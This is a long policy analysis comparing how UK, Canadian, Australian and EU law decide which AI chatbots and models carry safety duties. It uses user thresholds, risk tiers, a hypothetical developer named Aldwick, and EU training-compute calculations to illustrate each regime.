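Ofcom placed Wikipedia on a list of "emerging" services, separate from Category 1. These services have at least 75% of the users that a Category 1 condition requires. Being listed brings no extra duties, so although Wikimedia lost in court, it has avoided the outcome it feared, at least for now.

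Ministers knew early on that the thresholds might catch unexpected services. According to a letter reproduced in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), the judgment revealed that a minister, Maggie Jones, called a meeting in July 2024 about possible "outliers" in Category 1, including Google Maps and Amazon. Neither is on the register. The requester asked for Ofcom's correspondence about them, but Ofcom refused because finding it would take more than 18 hours. In July Ofcom said it would publish in the coming months its decisions on the services it had categorised.

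A company on the register has one month to appeal to a tribunal, and an appeal suspends its extra duties until the tribunal decides. Under the EU law, Amazon and Zalando remained subject to their extra duties while they challenged their designations.

### ChatGPT Search and Feed Deep Dive

Ofcom's register includes two AI search tools, ChatGPT Search and Feed Deep Dive, in Category 2A alongside Google Search and Bing. Feed Deep Dive is a search assistant that Meta built into Facebook.

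Notes on the register limit both entries. OpenAI's extra duties apply to the design and operation of ChatGPT's search engine and to the search content it presents. Ofcom says it has not found that these duties cover the entire chatbot where its output "does not amount to search content", and it makes the same point about Feed Deep Dive.

This is clearer than the European Commission's short explanation of its ChatGPT decision, which did not settle how plain chat is treated. It also means a very large chatbot can be on the UK register even though the extra duties don't apply to many of its conversations.

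### Canada's two routes

Marc Miller, Canada's culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) argued that existing laws respond after harm has happened, but that very little requires online services to prevent it. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and keep under-16s from having accounts on certain social media services. The age limit would not apply to chatbots.

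The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that meets all five of these conditions:

- It communicates over the internet.
- The public in Canada can reach it through a website or an app.
- It holds conversations in natural language and gives adaptive, human-like responses.
- Over several interactions or sessions, it is capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, such as friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support.
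- Its developer or operator has not fully determined its responses in advance.

Like California's test, the fourth condition depends on what the chatbot can do. The law firm Osler expects the definition to extend to general assistants, and possibly to tutors and fitness coaches that encourage people over many sessions. Osler also asks whether a company could stay outside the definition by banning companionship in its terms of service, and the bill does not settle this.

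Regulations could exclude a system that "exclusively" serves a purpose they specify, much like California's exemption for bots used only for customer service. Osler thinks general-purpose systems are unlikely to qualify for this exclusion.

A chatbot that fits the definition would come under the safety duties only if it also reached a user threshold, which the cabinet would set by regulation, or if the cabinet designated it by name. To designate a chatbot below the threshold, the cabinet would have to be satisfied that the chatbot "poses a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada".

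The bill contains no figure for the threshold. The cabinet could divide chatbots into types, set a threshold for each type, and decide how to count users. The Commission could require any chatbot service, including one the law did not yet regulate, to provide the information needed to check its number of users. A company that refused could face a penalty.

Designation matters more in Canada than it would in the UK. A small UK forum outside Ofcom's categories still has the basic duties, but a Canadian chatbot below the threshold would have none of the bill's safety duties unless the cabinet designated it.

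### Tumbler Ridge and the duties on chatbots

In February 2026 there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over violent content but had not told the police. The case made Canadians ask what an AI company should do when a user appears likely to kill someone.

MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) says the victims loom over the bill. It quotes Miller, who cited Tumbler Ridge to a parliamentary committee as an example of the real-world consequences of online hate.

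Several of the duties apply to such a case. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intent to seriously hurt someone, a regulated chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Each company must also report any criteria it uses for contacting the police and how often it has contacted them.

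The bill would not directly require a company to call the police. A company could keep a high threshold for reporting and still meet the transparency duty if it disclosed that threshold. Public criticism or the Commission's guidelines might persuade it to lower the threshold.

Operators would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate seven kinds of harmful content, including content that induces a child to self-harm and content that incites violence. They would have to take adequate measures to prevent chatbots from posing as human or as licensed professionals, encouraging suicide, or using manipulative techniques to build an attachment that may lead someone to withdraw from other people. Because the duty is to take adequate measures, one bad reply would not automatically be a breach.

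Each operator must submit a safety plan to the Commission and publish most of it. The operator must also let users flag problems and provide a contact person for their concerns. If the chatbot gives access to pornography, the operator must check users' ages.

Breaking these rules could cost a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as defying an order from the Commission, the maximum rises to C$20 million or 5%. A company that exercised due diligence would have a defence.

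Tumbler Ridge helps explain these duties, but it is a weak argument for the power to designate small chatbots. It involved ChatGPT, which has so many users that almost any plausible threshold would cover it. The case for that power depends on products such as companion and therapy apps, which can affect people deeply even with few users.

### A therapy app with 200,000 users

Suppose a small company builds a therapy-style companion app on Aldwick's model, and the app has 200,000 monthly users in the UK and the same number in Canada. Each user talks privately to an AI counsellor that remembers earlier sessions. The app cannot search the web or produce pornography, and its users have no contact with each other.

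In the UK, this app is outside the Online Safety Act for the same reasons as Aldwick's original companion app, so even the Act's basic duties do not apply to it.

The company then adds a peer-support forum with direct messages. This makes the app a user-to-user service, so the company must assess the risk of illegal content in the forum. If children are likely to use the forum, the company must also protect them. The forum would need more than 15 times as many users to reach Category 2B. To reach Category 1, it would need more than 35 times as many, plus a recommender system and a sharing feature. Even in those categories, the counsellor's private replies would still fall outside the Act on Ofcom's reading.

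In Canada, the original app probably meets all five conditions. The bill names therapeutic support as one kind of relationship, and the model generates its replies as it goes. An older therapy app that chose every reply from a script would fail the last condition. The same counsellor inside the toymaker's talking bear might fail the second condition, because the bear is neither a website nor an application. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed argues that the bill should cover such devices, since they can form the same kinds of relationship.

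If the Canadian threshold were one million users for every chatbot, the app would not be regulated automatically, but the cabinet could still designate it. Osler gives a similar example of a small service built around intimacy or therapeutic support. If the cabinet instead set a threshold of 100,000 users for therapy-style chatbots, the app would be covered without anyone judging it individually.

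Once regulated, the company would have to redesign how the counsellor handles crises. If one user in a hundred mentioned suicidal thoughts in a month, the app would have to interrupt conversations with 2,000 people. This duty could save lives when the counsellor can't respond adequately. But a person who mentions a passing thought may stop confiding in the app if it interrupts each time, and the bill gives the operator little room to decide that continuing the conversation would be better.

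The duty on professional deception may not cover all dangerous advice. An AI counsellor that calls itself "Dr Lane" and tells a user to stop taking antidepressants could clearly break it, but the same advice might not count as this kind of deception if the counsellor made clear that it was an AI with no medical licence. Bad medical advice is also not in itself one of the seven kinds of harmful content, although regulations could add further types of harmful behaviour.

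Small chatbot companies get less explicit allowance for their size than small social networks do. When the Commission judges whether a social network's measures against harmful content are adequate, it must consider the network's size and its operator's technical and financial capacity. The equivalent section on chatbots has no such list. The maximum penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of yearly revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with revenue of C$2 million could face a penalty of up to C$10 million, even though 3% of its revenue is C$60,000. The Commission would have to consider the company's ability to pay when it set the actual amount.

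The cabinet would first have to find out that the app was dangerous. The Commission could ask how many people used it, but the bill gives it no comparable power to demand a risk assessment for an unregulated chatbot. The formal channel for public submissions about harmful chatbot behaviour covers only regulated chatbots. Evidence might instead come from journalists, doctors, researchers or an inquest into a user's death. The government could ask the Commission for a report, but that would help only if somebody had already raised concerns about the app.

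### Is a cabinet risk test too unpredictable?

A company can monitor its user numbers and prepare as it approaches a threshold. It is much less able to predict when ministers will consider its product a "significant risk of harm", which the bill does not define. A newspaper story about one death might lead the cabinet to designate one therapy app but not a more dangerous rival. Investors might then avoid all therapy apps, including those that help people who cannot get an appointment with a human therapist.

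The bill also requires less evidence for designating a single chatbot than for adding a new category of online service, such as games. Before the cabinet can add a category, the Commission must analyse the risk to children, report its results and recommend the change. The cabinet can designate a single chatbot without a recommendation from the Commission. The minister may request relevant information from the Commission but doesn't have to. Ireland's regulator must weigh a list of factors and consult the provider when it considers an optional designation.

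In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Ottawa law professor Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to regulations. Geist is mainly concerned with the social media ban, but the same problem affects chatbots. Even the supposedly predictable user threshold is unknown. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* says nobody will know the law's precise scope until the government circulates draft regulations.

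Supporters can reply that a fixed list of risks would soon be out of date. *Canada's Bill C-34* (Sookman, 2026) gives this as the usual argument for leaving details to regulations, along with the objection that doing so transfers Parliament's power to unaccountable officials. Few of the legislators who wrote the first online safety laws were thinking about an app that could act as someone's therapist. A power to name a product lets the government respond without waiting years for a new statute.

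The uncertainty is also less severe than under a vague duty that already applied to everyone. The therapy app's owner cannot break the duties on regulated chatbots until the cabinet designates the app, and designation gives the owner notice that those duties apply. The cabinet must designate the app by regulation, so the decision will be public, and the owner can ask a court to review it.

That reply justifies a risk test, but it doesn't justify so few steps before a designation. Parliament could require the Commission to assess the chatbot, hear from the company and publish its reasons. It could also list factors to consider, such as the users' ages and the severity of possible harm, and guarantee time to comply, as the EU does by giving designated services four months. In an urgent case, the cabinet could make a temporary designation while the Commission completed its assessment.

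These safeguards would depend on a regulator that does not yet exist. The law firm Torys (2026) notes that the cabinet must first designate a minister, appoint the Commission's members and choose its chair. Geist quotes an opposition MP as saying the government estimates that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to be appointed and to make rules or give guidance. A small chatbot could harm many people in that time, which is the best argument for letting the cabinet act alone at first.

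Parliament still has time to change the test. On 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca. Miller has said he is open to amendments, and the government can use its majority to decide which pass. The best-known disputes concern the age ban and the definition of hate, so the chatbot test may receive less attention. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, an AI safety advocate, called the bill a good first step but said its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details (rdnewsnow, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026).

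The UK could face a similar choice. Ministers could use their new power over AI services to create another register with threshold conditions. If they copied the existing categories, the therapy app would again be too small for any extra duties. They could avoid this by applying basic duties to chatbots of every size, or by making risk a condition in its own right, as Australia has done in its industry codes.

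## What happens when risk alone sets the duties?

Since 9 March 2026, a binding industry code in Australia has set the duties of many AI services according to the risk that children there will use them to produce harmful material. A chatbot needs no minimum number of users to be covered, so a companion app with 2,000 users can have stricter duties than a general assistant with two million. Under Canada's bill, by contrast, a small chatbot would have no duties unless the cabinet designated it.

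### What the service can produce

Industry associations wrote the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registered it. The code applies to "designated internet services", a broad category of websites and apps that are neither social media nor messaging services. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) puts services that generate material with AI in this category. A separate code for social media has its own rules for companion chatbots.

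eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) defines a "high impact generative AI" service as one that lets people produce material with machine learning and is capable of producing a restricted kind. There are five restricted kinds: online pornography, high-impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence. A service falls outside the definition if its controls make the risk of producing such material "immaterial".

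Most large language models could write a violent or sexual scene if nothing stopped them, so whether a service meets the Australian definition usually depends on its controls. California's companion chatbot law also has a capability test, but it concerns whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship. An AI girlfriend that reliably refused to produce restricted material would probably meet California's definition but not Australia's, however attached its users became.

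The definition gives no figure for an immaterial risk. Suppose a chatbot produces self-harm material in one conversation out of every 10,000. If 50,000 Australian teenagers each have 30 conversations a month, 150 of those 1.5 million conversations contain such material. The company could call the risk immaterial because the rate is 0.01%, and a regulator could disagree because the material appears in 150 conversations a month.

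### How a risk becomes a tier

A company whose service fits the definition must assess each of the five kinds of material separately. For each kind, the service is in Tier 1 if the risk that Australian children will generate that material is high, Tier 2 if the risk is moderate, and Tier 3 if it is low. When a service seems to fall between two tiers, eSafety tells the company to choose the higher one, because a single risky feature can increase harm.

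In its risk assessment, the company must consider how many Australians, and how many Australian children, use their accounts each month, so far as this is relevant. It must also consider the service's purpose, its terms of use, the likely ages of its users, its safety features and any changes it expects. The code does not assign weights to these factors. A company could argue that a small audience lowers its risk, but it must still do the assessment.

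The code assigns some services a tier, or their own list of duties, without a full assessment.

| Kind of service | Must it assess its risk? | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI service made mainly to generate one restricted kind of material | Not for that kind | Tier 1 for that kind |
| Any other high impact generative AI service | Yes, for all five kinds | Tier 1, 2 or 3 for each kind |
| Pornography, gore or pro-suicide site | Not for its main material | Tier 1 for that material |
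| Ordinary business, news, health or government site | No | Tier 3 |
| Enterprise service | No | Tier 3 |
| Platform that distributes AI models | No | A separate list of duties |

An ordinary business site with a help bot can stay in Tier 3, provided the chat is only for business, information or support. But a site cannot use this category if it fits another one. A retailer might therefore unintentionally run a high impact generative AI service if its loosely filtered bot would write a guide to self-harm.

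### Aldwick's companion app in Tier 1

Aldwick's original companion app, in which each user talks privately to an invented friend, fell outside the UK's Online Safety Act. Suppose Aldwick offers it in Australia, and staff test it by posing as teenagers. The filters block nearly all pornography, but in long, emotional conversations the app often stops refusing and describes ways to self-harm. Aldwick cannot call that risk immaterial, so the app is a high impact generative AI service. The risk from one kind of material is enough to put the app in this category, and Aldwick must then assess all five kinds.

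| Material | What the tests find | Risk | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online pornography | Filters block nearly every attempt | Low | 3 |
| High-impact sexually explicit material | Some long role-plays get past the filters | Moderate | 2 |
| Self-harm material | Refusals often fail in emotional conversations | High | 1 |
| High-impact violence | Users can sometimes turn a story into gore | Moderate | 2 |
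| Instructions for violence | The app refuses consistently | Low | 3 |

Because self-harm material is in Tier 1, Aldwick must check users' ages and control access, where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. It can do this before letting anyone use the app, or only before letting them generate self-harm material. The second option is awkward for a chatbot, since a conversation about school can turn into one about self-harm. Aldwick might have to give everyone a stricter version of the friend until they prove they are adults. It must also keep testing whether its age checks work.

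Tier 1 has other duties as well. Aldwick must:

- put a reporting tool inside the app and train the staff who handle reports
- employ or have access to enough qualified people to oversee safety
- provide a place for safety information, including how to contact counselling services
- refer complaints about serious breaches of the code to eSafety if it cannot resolve them in reasonable time
- look for ways to reduce the risk before making a change likely to increase it significantly.

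In Tier 2, Aldwick can choose between checking ages and preventing the app from producing the material. If it chooses prevention, it must regularly test its models and promptly adjust them. None of the measures for generative AI services is specific to Tier 3, so the provider of a chatbot rated low for all five kinds would have to do little beyond keeping a record of its assessment and repeating the assessment after a change that would raise the chatbot's tier.

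These duties are meant to protect children. The Tier 1 rules do not require the AI friend to refuse to discuss self-harm methods with an adult who has passed the age check. A separate standard, in force since December 2024, covers unlawful material such as child sexual abuse and instructions for extreme violence, for users of any age.

The code has no separate category for eating disorders either. If the friend gives a 14-year-old a starvation diet, the code's generative AI measures apply only if the diet counts as one of the five kinds, most plausibly self-harm material.

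### Companies that supply models

The code treats supplying businesses with trained AI models for use in their own products as an enterprise service. Aldwick's sales of model access are therefore in Tier 3, even if its own companion app is in Tier 1 for self-harm.

The small company that built a therapy app on Aldwick's model has to assess that app itself. This makes sense because the company chooses the app's audience, instructions and personality. But the company may be unable to retrain the model or see why it fails. In that case, the code's guidance is that the company should rely on whatever other safeguards it has. Aldwick could fix the model for every customer at once, but its duties under the code are much lighter. eSafety lists one duty that applies even in Tier 3, to report significant changes in functionality that affect the risk of children using AI to generate pornography or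 self-harm material.

Platforms that let people upload and download AI models, as Hugging Face does, don't have to do a risk assessment. They must have terms that require customers to obey Australian content law, take proportionate action against customers who break those terms, and give the public a way to report problems. Material that someone generates elsewhere with a downloaded model is not part of the platform's service.

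This avoids making a platform test every model it hosts, which Rei-Anderson feared could happen in the UK. But the same light duties apply even if visitors can run a model on the platform itself to generate restricted material. A teenager could get the same self-harm instructions there as from Aldwick's app, without the Tier 1 age check.

### Can companies grade themselves?

Aldwick decides whether its risk is immaterial and, if not, which tier it belongs in. It could get a lower rating by running easy tests. For example, it could test only short conversations, even though the friend stops refusing in long ones.

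The code limits this freedom. A company must plan its assessment in writing, use people with relevant skills, and record the reasons for its conclusion. eSafety can demand these documents. If a company claims that controls make the risk immaterial, and that its chatbot therefore falls outside the generative AI category, it must usually still assess whether children could encounter pornography or self-harm material on the service. A company also cannot give a low risk rating to the kind of material its service mainly exists to generate.

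All of this depends on eSafety asking. Companies that rate themselves below Tier 1 don't have to tell eSafety, so it may not know which ratings to question. It can also request a report on how a company complies, but only once in any 12 months. No report is due before March 2027.

eSafety had started to question companion-chatbot companies before the code took effect. In October 2025, it sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children. An eSafety report later found that such chatbots were not doing enough, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. Notices of this kind let a regulator compare several companies' answers, which is a better check than reading one company's assessment of itself.

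The penalties are also indirect. eSafety can direct a company that breaches the code to comply. If the company ignores the direction, eSafety can seek a penalty in court, up to A$49.5 million per breach for a corporation at December 2025 values. A company that had underrated its risk could therefore wait for a direction before spending money on age checks. *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), published by ACS, Australia's professional body for technology workers, reports that eSafety has struggled to police the largest companies because it lacks resources and powers.

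The ACS has proposed that certified professionals carry out risk assessments, so that the assessments are "not just a box-ticking exercise". It also wants a senior officer living in Australia to be accountable for the quality of the assessments, according to ACS's *Google says Aussies face more age checks under 'duty of care'*. Certification would help prevent careless assessments, but it would do less to prevent dishonest ones if the assessor still worked for the company.

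### Covered unless exempt

On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law, which will replace the codes. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) reports that a review had concluded the existing framework had not kept pace with changes online. According to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law*, the bill passed the House of Representatives by 97 votes to 43 and the Senate by 36 to 23, where the government needed the Greens' support. The duty begins 12 months after the bill becomes law, so around the end of 2027. eSafety will therefore probably receive at most one compliance report from each company under the present code.

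The new law covers online services by default, but the minister can exempt those that pose little risk or have few Australian users. The September draft, Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), requires the minister to seek eSafety's advice first. An exemption can have conditions, and it can remove just one duty, such as the yearly risk assessment.

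User numbers can therefore still matter, but as grounds for exempting a service rather than for including it. Default coverage works well for a dangerous app with few users, because the duty applies even if nobody has discovered the danger. But it may also cover a local football club's website until someone writes an exemption. Small businesses raised this kind of concern, and the government promised to clarify that it meant to regulate social media platforms, according to HeadTopics' *Australians to gain right to sue social media companies*.

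At present, a company that underrates its risk can end up with fewer duties. Under the new law, the duty to protect users applies whatever the result of the assessment, and failing to carry out a proper assessment is itself a breach. The September draft requires companies to assess all reasonably foreseeable risks at least once a year and before any change that could add new ones. They must keep each assessment for six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request.

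Companies still have a reason to understate a risk, since a written record of a serious danger could be used against them in court. But a low rating will no longer take Aldwick's app out of Tier 1, because there will be no tiers. Aldwick will also no longer have the code's specific list of measures to follow, although eSafety may publish guidelines.

The draft may also change how model suppliers are treated. It places the duty on whoever provides a service or can control it from day to day. Aldwick does not run the therapy app, so the app's owner would be responsible for it. But Aldwick's sales to businesses could count as a separate online service, and the draft has no equivalent of the automatic Tier 3 rating for enterprise services. Aldwick might need an exemption to remain lightly regulated.

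### Private chats and emotional dependence

The draft's new category for AI services covers only those whose users can share what they generate by using another online service. Aldwick's companion app would not clearly fit if users could only talk to the AI friend. Read on its own, the category would repeat the gap in the UK's Online Safety Act.

The app is probably covered anyway, because the draft also refers to designated internet services, and eSafety already includes generative AI services in that category. When the law passed, the government said it covered AI chatbots and did not limit this to chatbots whose output people share. The draft exempts lawful private communications only if they are "solely between consenting adults", which excludes conversations with software.

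The draft's definition of harm suits such an app better than the code does. Its list of material harmful to children includes material that encourages disordered eating or gives instructions for it, so it would cover the starvation diet without any argument about whether the diet was self-harm material. It would apply whether the friend found the diet on a website or composed it.

The House of Representatives then added a harm that has more to do with a child's relationship with a chatbot than with any single message. An amendment by independent MP Kate Chaney, which the government supported, requires services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, the amendment does not ban children from using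 chatbots.

Suppose a 13-year-old tells Aldwick's AI friend that she is nervous about a party. If the friend replies that she doesn't need other people because she has it, Aldwick has a problem under the amendment. If the friend helps her think of things to say and asks the next day how the party went, the case is much less clear, since that reply is also intimate and may bring her back. The present code restricts nothing in either reply. The outcome may depend on Aldwick's records of how it designed the friend, as it might under New York's law.

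### Higher penalties and a right to sue

The Greens wanted to raise the maximum penalty from A$109.2 million to 10% of a company's global revenue. They settled for 5%, which is more than the original maximum for any company with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. They also won a right for users to sue. If the friend harms a child, the child's family will be able to claim damages from Aldwick without waiting for eSafety to act.

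Johnson and Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, expect that right to produce frivolous lawsuits. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026), they also argue that the bill's broad definitions make compliance harder and that its enforcement powers threaten encryption. They would prefer rules that narrowly target demonstrable harms. Still, a court claim gives users a remedy when a regulator is short of staff, and understaffing has been one of the codes' weaknesses.

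Google objected mainly to a section on pornography. The section covers any service where a child could foreseeably come across pornography, and requires age checks where feasible and practicable. Google told a Senate inquiry that this could force it to block under-18s from email, messaging and file storage. It asked Parliament to limit the section to services that mainly distribute pornography.

HeadTopics' *Google warns Australian teens could lose Gmail* notes that the bill did not expressly require companies to shut children out of a whole service. Google could instead hide pornography from users who had not proved their age, but in private email it would have to scan people's messages to find it. Google also complained that the government had removed privacy, which was in the September draft, from the factors companies must weigh. Under the same bill, companies were not to consider cost.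 That could be hard on the therapy app's owner, though a company's actions would still be judged partly by whether they were proportionate to the risk.

Google's narrower rule would not suit chatbots, because general assistants and companion apps can produce pornography even if that isn't their main purpose. An exception for email and private storage would address most of Google's concern and still leave Aldwick's app covered.

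The opposition objects mainly to the bill's effect on speech. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vague harms and large penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful posts. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said in the Australian Government's *Doorstop, Canberra* that "Big tech is not a protected species in Australia", and she has denied that the bill would enable political censorship.

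The September draft would have let the minister add to the list of harms without a new Act. This power worried critics most, and the government replaced it with a longer fixed list. The minister can still decide which services count as social media and which of their design features have harmful effects on behaviour. Anne Twomey, a constitutional lawyer, told the inquiry that Parliament was surrendering these decisions unnecessarily. These powers give the minister less direct influence over political speech than the power to add harms would have. Companies may still remove too much to avoid a penalty. That risk is greater for posts on a social network than for a companion app, because a cautious reply from an app does not silence anyone.

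Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. Companies may therefore have to prepare for a duty that takes effect only a few months before Australians vote.

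## How does the EU single out a general-purpose AI model?

Australia's industry code gives the strictest duties to whoever runs a risky chatbot, and light ones to the company that supplied the model. The EU's AI Act gives the supplier substantial duties, even if the public only uses its model inside other firms' products. The Act sets basic duties for general-purpose AI models and further duties for those with "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as making it easier to develop biological weapons. A model's class depends mainly on how much computation went into training it, which Aldwick can estimate before the model has any users.

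### What makes a model general-purpose?

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a developer cannot tell by measurement alone whether its model qualifies.

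Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

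The Commission chose 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A recital in the Act mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality. A model can meet one measure but not the other, as the Commission's examples show. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), took 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

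A model can also meet both conditions and still not be general-purpose. The Commission's example is a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that can only transcribe speech. It generates text but performs a narrow set of tasks. A model that only composes songs from lyrics is not general-purpose for the same reason. An unusually versatile model, however, would count as general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

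Aldwick's model writes, programs and converses, so it almost certainly counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission treats all of Aldwick's work on it from the main training run onward, including monthly updates, as work on the same model. A new main training run would create a new model.

### Two routes to systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, left this threshold unchanged.

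High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission takes this standard to rise as models improve. The training-compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations changes only when the Commission amends it by delegated act, which the Act requires it to do when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add other measures, such as test scores.

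### Calculating training compute

For many large language models that use all their parameters on every token, developers can estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters.

| Aldwick's options | Calculation | FLOP | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
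|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 120 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 100 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

Aldwick can therefore cross the threshold by making the model larger or training it on more text. It could also calculate the total number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, perform about 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days.

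The formula covers only the training itself. To find out whether a model is above 10<sup>25</sup>, Aldwick must also count other computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including computation used to generate private synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). If Aldwick generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100.

Suppose Aldwick selected some of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens from six trillion synthetic tokens generated by another model with 100 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all six trillion adds 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This raises the total from 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which puts the smaller model over the threshold too.

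Aldwick can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (a technique called distillation).

The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. If Aldwick reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the true figure could be from 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An honest estimate could therefore put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Aldwick must document its method and assumptions, so the Commission can at least check how it reached the number.

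### Notification and rebuttal

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, Aldwick must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. The Commission could learn about Aldwick's 120-billion-parameter model months before anyone uses it.

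If the smaller model's total is 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, Aldwick doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it must keep monitoring the figure. If another 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training later brings the total to 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>, Aldwick must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass 10<sup>25</sup>.

A model above the compute threshold counts as having systemic risk immediately, without the Commission decision that the Digital Services Act requires for a large platform.

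The AI Act's threshold creates a presumption that companies can rebut. Amazon had argued in court that the threshold in the Digital Services Act should have worked the same way. In its notification, Aldwick can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must provide evidence, such as test scores, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. If it argues that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

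Aldwick might have a reasonable case for its larger model. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and one that barely exceeds it may be well behind the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, more than 40 times as much as Aldwick's model. Aldwick would still need test scores, because a model can perform better than expected from its training compute.

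Aldwick could not rely on its safety filters in the EU. In Australia, effective filters can take a chatbot out of the generative AI category, but the European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must continue to assess and reduce.

Aldwick also has to comply while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send Aldwick a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when Aldwick learns of the decision. Aldwick must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

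### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), such a model may pose systemic risk through its reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a scientific panel sends it a "qualified alert" that a model may belong in the stricter class. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

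The Commission must consider seven criteria listed in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria on size, data, computation and types of input and output. The table applies all seven to Aldwick's smaller model, assuming it used no synthetic data.

| Criterion | Aldwick's smaller model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 100 billion |
| Quality or size of the training data | 15 trillion tokens |
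| Training computation, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Types of input and output | Text |
| Results of benchmarks and capability tests | Scores, autonomy and ability to use tools |
| Impact on the EU market through reach | Presumed high from 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| Number of registered end-users | No threshold |

If 12,000 European companies have accounts to use Aldwick's model, the Act presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. That is only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission would still have to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

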